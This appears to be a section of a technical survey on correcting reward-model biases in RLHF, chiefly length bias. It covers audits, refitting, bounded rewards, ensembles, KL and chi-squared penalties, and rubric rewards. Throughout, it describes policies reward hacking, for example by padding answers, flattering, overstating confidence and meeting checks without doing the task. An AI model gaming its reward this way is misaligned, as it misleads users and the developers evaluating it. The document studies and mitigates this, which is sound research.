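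### Finding features for the panel

A panel that covers only familiar biases will miss others. Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy's automated audit of Skywork-Llama-8B searches for candidates without access to the reward model's internals. It describes possible biases in ordinary language, then tests them with rewrites of equal length. A feature counts as a likely bias if the reward model scores responses containing it higher and a strong language model rates them lower. One such feature was a fabricated quotation attributed to a named official, which few developers would think to test for.

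As in other rewriting experiments, a rewrite may change more than the intended feature. The method also inherits the language model's preferences, so it can't find a bias that the language model shares with the reward model. The results describe how the reward model scores fixed responses. Some of the features they identify may never appear in the optimised policies' answers, so a developer should count them there.

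### Reading the results

Suppose a developer tests a length correction with two reference policies and gets the results below, which are invented. Each figure is the corrected policy's average minus the uncorrected policy's, with a 95% margin of error.

| Measure | Reference policy 1 | Reference policy 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length, tokens | −60 ± 8 | −75 ± 9 |
| Quality of open-ended answers, 0–100 | +3.1 ± 1.2 | −2.4 ± 1.3 |
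| Accuracy on factual questions, points | +0.4 ± 1.5 | −4.0 ± 1.6 |
| Stated confidence, points | +0.5 ± 1.0 | +3.2 ± 1.1 |
| Correct answers abandoned, points | −0.8 ± 2.5 | +1.0 ± 2.6 |
| Bullet points per answer | +1.4 ± 0.5 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

With the first reference policy, the correction improved the answers but also made the policy use more bullet points, so the result is success with a side shift. Whether the extra bullet points are acceptable depends on the users. With the second policy, quality and factual accuracy fell while confidence rose, so the result is harmful substitution. Averaging the two columns would hide this failure. It would be fair to recommend the correction for the first policy, but not as a general repair to the reward model.

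The developer should next check how far the second pair of policies moved from their reference. If the corrected policy moved much less, the comparison may mostly reflect the smaller spread of the scores, and the developer should repeat it at equal KL divergence. If both policies moved equally far, the runs at partial strength can show whether the full correction was too strong.

Suppose instead that every difference except length had been within its margin. The correction may have changed only length, or the margins may be too wide to reveal another effect. If the KL divergence between the corrected and uncorrected policies is clearly larger than the change in length can explain, the policy has probably changed in some way that the panel doesn't measure.

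The margins can also produce false alarms. If three untargeted features each have a 95% margin and their errors are independent, there is about a 14% chance that at least one will appear to shift by luck alone. Lamparth and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider a missed shift worse. A developer who finds one surprising shift can repeat the runs with new seeds before acting on it.

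One measure of quality is not enough. In the GRPO experiment, testing on MMLU alone would not have shown the loss of accuracy on TriviaQA.

### What published methods have reported

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting reward models or preference training, and none reported enough to establish a clean success.

| Evidence about true reward on the policy | Works |
|---|---|
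| It fell in at least one setting | 5 |
| It rose, but the works did not track a stated panel of other features | 12 |
| Nobody measured it, or isolated the correction's effect on it | 13 |

The first group includes the calibration of Huang and colleagues and the probe of Fein and colleagues, because each did worse than no correction for at least one reward model in the best-of-64 tests. It also includes R-DPO, because its win rate fell from about 56% to about 45% in one summarisation setting. Park and colleagues had described this fall as not statistically significant, but Lamparth and colleagues estimate that it is. The disagreement is hard to settle because each setting had only one training run.

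In the second group, Srivastava and colleagues come closest to the required evidence. The 2026 conference version of their paper on CROME includes policies trained with DPO, which had a length-controlled win rate of 59.9% with CROME and 52.4% with the ordinary reward model. They also measured how often the responses chosen by best-of-N refused harmless requests, and the rate was 0.1 to 0.7 points higher with CROME at every number of samples. The increase is small, but most papers would not have detected it. None of the 30 papers measured how confident the resulting policy was.

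The survey introduced the standard it applies, so most earlier researchers could not have known to meet it. It shows that evidence is missing, and many of the 12 corrections with better policies may well be clean successes. The researchers who develop corrections cannot supply this evidence entirely by themselves. A fair comparison would require benchmarks that supply common reference policies and optimise them against each submitted reward, and the benchmarks' developers would need to know which features each correction might disturb.

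## What to do when a correction fails

The right response to a failed correction depends on why it failed. If the coefficient was wrong, the developer can reduce it or refit it. If the policy began exploiting another feature instead, that feature may need correcting too. If flaws in the reward keep emerging during training, limiting the optimisation may help more than another correction.

### When the coefficient is wrong

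Overcorrecting can reverse a bias without changing a reward model's average accuracy. Shinoda and colleagues applied two length corrections to FsfairX and tested it on RM-Bench, where style favours the correct answer in easy pairs and the wrong answer in hard ones.

| Correction | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.4% | 75.7% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty | 82.4% | 77.1% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
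| Local fit | 59.6% | 74.1% | 80.1% | 71.3% |

With Huang and colleagues' local fit, the reward model did much better when the wrong answer had the more elaborate style. The fixed penalty removed less and had the best average. This suggests that a weaker local fit would have done better. Testing the fit at several strengths on an optimised policy could check this.

If a correction's slope came from unsuitable data, weakening the correction doesn't help much, but the developer can refit the slope on the current policy's responses. This takes little work when the correction is applied to finished scores. GRPO already samples and scores several responses to each prompt, so a new within-prompt slope needs only a regression. Retraining a reward model on the policy's responses takes far more work, because people or AI judges would have to label new pairs.

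Refitting can also leave the correction out of date, because each new correction changes the policy and the new policy's responses give a different slope. Suppose the reward is $\ell + \ell^2$, the length part of an earlier example, and length is the only feature. In each round, the developer trains a policy from the same reference, fits the slope of the original reward on that policy's responses, and subtracts it in the next round. If the policy's average length is $m$, the fitted slope is $1 + 2m$.

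| KL penalty | Slope subtracted, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\beta = 6$ | 0 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 1.125 |
| $\beta = 4$ | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| $\beta = 3$ | 0 | 3 | −3 | 9 |

Subtracting a length slope of 1 would keep average length where it started. With $\beta = 6$, the refits approach that value. With $\beta = 4$, they keep alternating between no correction and one twice as strong as needed, and with $\beta = 3$, each refit overshoots by more than the last. Moving only halfway to each new slope fixes the problem at $\beta = 4$, reaching 1 in the second round.

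This invented reward curves upwards, which is the difficult case. If the reward flattens as responses get longer, as it did in Zhao and colleagues' dialogue data, a similar calculation gives refits that settle without overshooting. Refitting is also limited because the slope becomes harder to estimate if training makes the policy's responses similar in length, and because a slope fitted to the policy's own responses still includes the credit that longer responses earn for useful content.

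### When the policy shifts to another feature

If correcting for length makes a policy more confident, the obvious next step is to correct for confidence too. In the earlier three-feature example, the reward was $\ell + c + q$, and only quality $q$ mattered. Removing the length and confidence terms leaves only $q$. At the same KL divergence from the reference, average quality then rises from 0.325 to 0.40 and average confidence falls from 0.125 to zero.

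Now suppose the reward also includes flattery with a weight of 1, and flattery has a correlation of −0.4 with length and none with the other features. The same double correction again brings confidence to zero, but average flattery rises from 0.15 to 0.30 and quality falls from 0.325 to 0.30. A developer who measured only length, confidence and quality would see the small loss of quality but not that flattery had replaced the old biases.

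Lamparth and colleagues say that finding no substitution after correcting several features shows only that none occurred among the features measured. To show even this, the features must be measured on the optimised policy.

Corrections can also interfere with one another. Shinoda and colleagues tuned their neuron edits for five features together, with seven possible settings for each, and tried 100 of the 16,807 combinations. One edit was meant to reduce a preference for many paragraphs, yet accuracy fell by about a point on pairs where the better answer had fewer paragraphs. But leaving out that edit made the trained policy worse, and the researchers suspect that the edits interact.

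### Bounded rewards

A reward model's remaining flaws matter more as the policy earns higher rewards. Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, propose a reward that levels off. Their method, Preference as Reward (PAR), compares the score of the policy's response with the score of a reference response to the same prompt:

$$r_{\text{PAR}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

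Most of their experiments average this over ten reference responses. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the result is the reward model's estimate of how often the policy's response would beat a reference response. Any constant the reward model adds for a particular prompt cancels out, which avoids one difficulty with applying a single threshold to open-ended questions.

Suppose padding raises the original score by 0.5. If the response starts level with the reference, PAR raises its reward by 0.12. If it is already 4 points ahead, the same padding adds only 0.007. The policy still gains from padding, but much less once its scores are high. PAR doesn't change the ranking of responses to a prompt, so it has no effect on best-of-N.

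Fu and colleagues trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model with PPO and compared the results after one pass through the training prompts. The length-controlled win rates below are against the starting model, with DeepSeek-V3 as judge.

| Reward | Win rate | Average length |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 50.0% | 899 |
| Ordinary reward | 0.1% | 2,008 |
| ODIN | 0.0% | 3,672 |
| Clipped to one standard deviation around the running average | 0.0% | 3,096 |
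| Average of five reward models' weights | 60.7% | 1,073 |
| Rescaled between the running minimum and maximum | 67.0% | 1,159 |
| PAR | 70.8% | 1,207 |

ODIN's quality head was trained to be uncorrelated with length, yet the policy trained with it wrote the longest responses of all. The correction failed under optimisation, although the KL penalty was weak, with a coefficient of 0.005. In separate runs with the ordinary reward, raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate, and so did a fixed ceiling on the reward. The clipped reward may have failed because its limits rose with the policy's average score.

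PAR mainly delays or prevents collapse. Fu and colleagues report that it does little to improve the best checkpoint, so a developer who stopped ordinary PPO at the right moment might do nearly as well. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, and one of the four base models they tested, Qwen3-4B, didn't collapse even with the ordinary reward.

### Combining several reward models

Another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores, in the hope that they make different mistakes. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested this with T5 models of up to 3 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. They pretrained five copies of each size from different random seeds, then trained five reward models from each copy.

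The 25 reward models for a task were almost equally accurate on held-out preferences, but two models from different pretraining runs picked different responses in best-of-16 more than half the time. Their rankings diverged further as a policy was trained, especially under a weak KL penalty. Ensembles did better than single reward models, and ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in later training.

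The Bradley-Terry loss lets each reward model add its own constant for each prompt, so a median or minimum of several models' scores would be meaningless. To fix this, Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to the training loss that keeps the two scores in each pair centred near zero. They then tried combining the scores with the mean, the median, and the mean minus the standard deviation, which lowers the reward when the models' scores differ. The minimum worked less well.

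Ensembles are poorly suited to correcting length bias because reward models trained on the same preferences tend to share it. If each model's score is the true reward plus a shared bias $b$ and an independent error, averaging five models cuts the standard deviation of the independent error by more than half but leaves $b$ unchanged. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with ensembles, policies trained for summary quality still became too verbose, those trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, and assistants overused formulaic layouts. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, the trained policy approaches the one that the models' shared, biased average reward would produce.

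### Why a KL penalty may not be enough

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty can fail completely if the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. A policy can then produce a few responses with enormous erroneous rewards and otherwise behave like the reference model. Its average reward rises and the penalty stays small, but its answers are no better.

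In an invented example, the reference produces a response with an error above $t$ with probability $t^{-3}$. The policy raises that probability to $1/t$, which adds roughly 1 or more to its average reward.

| Error above | Probability, reference | Probability, policy | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.000001 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.000000001 | 0.001 | 0.013 | 1,000 |
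| 10,000 | 0.000000000001 | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 10,000 |

When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get the same gain with a smaller KL penalty by producing more extreme responses less often. This doesn't work when the errors are normally distributed. Producing errors above 10 standard deviations a tenth of the time would require a KL divergence of about 5, whereas shifting the whole distribution up by 1 standard deviation gives about the same average gain and requires only 0.5.

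Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. They also searched for token sequences with unusually high scores. Using the highest-scoring sequence 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of about 13 and raised the average reward by less than 0.03. Heavy tails are therefore an unlikely explanation for length bias in models like these. A per-token bonus can't add up without limit either, because responses have a maximum length.

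Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, weakening the KL penalty can raise quality without limit. They suspect the errors are not independent in practice, because real policies get worse under strong optimisation. Length bias is consistent with this, since longer answers often differ in quality too. A bounded reward rules out the heavy-tailed failure, but it can discard information when extreme values are real, as with the profits of a stock-trading system.

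Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, replace the KL penalty with one based on the chi-squared divergence:

$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} - 1\right]$$

This averages the probability ratio itself, where KL averages its logarithm, so it rises steeply when a policy favours responses the reference would almost never produce. In the table above, it grows as the KL divergence shrinks. It also comes with a guarantee. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the reward model's scores and the true reward on the reference policy's responses, and measure both gains in standard deviations on those responses. Then

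$$\text{true gain} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\text{measured gain} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

If $\rho = 0.8$ and both the measured gain and $\chi^2$ are 1, the true reward must have risen by at least half a standard deviation. But a developer who can't measure the true reward has to guess $\rho$.

Laidlaw and colleagues tested this in RLHF, using a larger reward model as the true reward. The starting policy scored 16.37, and training without a penalty reduced this to 9.16. Training with the best KL penalty gave 16.81, and with the best chi-squared penalty 16.94. The gap between the two penalties is smaller than the standard deviation across five KL runs, which was 0.27, so nearly all the benefit came from having a penalty rather than from which one was used. The larger reward model may also share the smaller one's length bias, in which case this test would not detect it.

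Laidlaw and colleagues' full method penalises a policy for differing from the starting policy in the situations it reaches as well as in its actions. Penalising actions alone is equivalent for a single reply to a prompt, but the two penalties can differ for an agent that takes many steps. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalties on the situations reached improved on the starting policy, while KL penalties on actions alone did not. In *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026) instead train the policy against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the available one. This improved worst-case results over Laidlaw and colleagues' method, but it also requires choosing a correlation.

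These limits restrict how far the policy moves from its reference, but none of them removes the reward for length. A policy can write noticeably longer answers without moving very far.

### When users want a particular length

Many disputes over length arise because the prompt doesn't say how long the answer should be. A question about a tennis player could call for two sentences in a voice assistant or several pages in a research tool. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) proposes stating a limit in the prompt and checking compliance separately from quality.

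The method turns existing preference pairs into pairs with word limits. Suppose annotators preferred a 120-word answer to a 60-word one. One new pair has a limit of 130 words, which both answers meet, so the preference stays the same. Another has a limit between 60 and 120 words, so the shorter answer wins because the longer one exceeds the limit. If the preferred answer was the shorter one, it wins both new pairs. The researchers applied this to 3,200 pairs, leaving out those whose answers were within 10 words of each other, and trained with DPO on the old and new pairs together. The resulting models broke fewer limits and won more comparisons.

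In the evaluation, an answer over the length limit loses automatically. Otherwise, an AI judge compares it with a baseline answer, seeing the original question without the limit. In 2024 results, which are now mostly of historical interest, GPT-4 Turbo exceeded the limit 49% of the time, Claude 3 Opus 37%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct only 7%.

A program can check a word limit exactly, so the reward model no longer has to infer what length the user wanted. But if the reward model still scores longer answers higher, a policy can increase its reward by using every word allowed. A narrow range of acceptable lengths would leave less room for this. If the user doesn't set a limit, someone else has to choose one. Choosing it by the type of question brings back the problem that ALBM tries to solve by adjusting its length reward to the prompt.

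Training on length limits can also damage other abilities. *LARFT* (2026) reports that plain reinforcement learning on length instructions lowered Llama-3.1-8B's score on IFEval, a general instruction-following test, from 85.9 to 73.4. A policy can also learn to satisfy the checks without doing the task. *LIFT* (2026), a benchmark and training set for general instruction following, made its reward harder to exploit in this way by scoring content as well as compliance.

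### Replacing the reward model with a rubric

Some developers have stopped using a single learned score for open-ended questions. They give an AI judge a rubric, a list of weighted criteria written for each prompt, and reward the policy for the share of those criteria its response meets. This makes the reward easier to inspect, but it can create a new incentive to write at length.

For the rubric experiments mentioned earlier, Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 12,956 criteria from 500 prompts by what the judge had to check. Criteria that reward including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of writing, carried 90.2% of the weight, while those that penalise errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. It is much easier to list what a good answer should mention than every way it could be wrong or bloated.

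During training on medical questions, the average response grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters. Among responses to the same prompt at different stages of training, length correlated with success on the inclusion criteria (0.53) but almost not at all with success on the other criteria. Longer responses also contained more incorrect claims, mainly because they contained more claims overall. The proportion of claims that were wrong had no clear relation to success on the inclusion criteria.

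A better judge reduced the problem but didn't solve it. On medical questions, responses became 4.1 times as long with a weak judge and 2.8 times as long with a strong one. Three stronger models compared the policy trained with the strong judge to the starting model. They chose the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but chose the starting model on 78.4% when they didn't.

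That reversal may overstate the harm, because the instructions for judging without the rubric asked about conciseness and said that a long list with several errors should score below a shorter, accurate answer. Mahmoud and colleagues also stress that their evidence is correlational, since they didn't train a policy on rubrics with the weights changed. But the link with length is strong enough that replacing a reward model with a rubric shouldn't count as a correction for length bias.

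Several newer methods try to make rubrics harder to exploit. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) notes that when rewards are added together, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by meeting several easy ones. It considers grouping criteria so that a response must meet all of them to earn credit. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) leaves out a random subset of criteria at each step, and *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training. Dropping criteria at random seems unlikely to help much with length, because most of the remaining criteria would still reward adding content. Penalising errors and irrelevant material more heavily would address the imbalance more directly.

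### Whether to fix one bias at a time

Researchers disagree about how much to trust a correction to one feature when nobody has tested it on an optimised policy. Fein and colleagues argue that simple biases are worth removing individually, and that a correction that needs few resources can be useful even if it doesn't remove a bias completely. Their evidence is the probe's results on length and hedging in five reward models.

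Developers often discover a bias only after training, correct it, and train again. Lamparth and colleagues worry that each correction can shift the policy onto another feature, so the next round may begin with a bias that the last one created. Their evidence is the proof about fixed data and the GRPO run with a length penalty.

Fein and colleagues' results come from scoring and selecting existing responses, not from training a policy. The GRPO run did train a policy, but with a hand-set penalty, so it doesn't show that a probe would cause the same damage. The concern about successive rounds of correction is plausible, but it is inferred from single corrections.

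The two groups also overlap, since Fein and Lamparth worked on both papers, and the paper on probes warns that correcting one feature may redirect a bias. Both groups agree that simple biases are real and that some corrections reduce them. In practice, they disagree about whether to use a correction before anyone has tested it on a policy. A developer using best-of-N can remove the probe if the results are worse, but removing a correction after a long training run means training the policy again.
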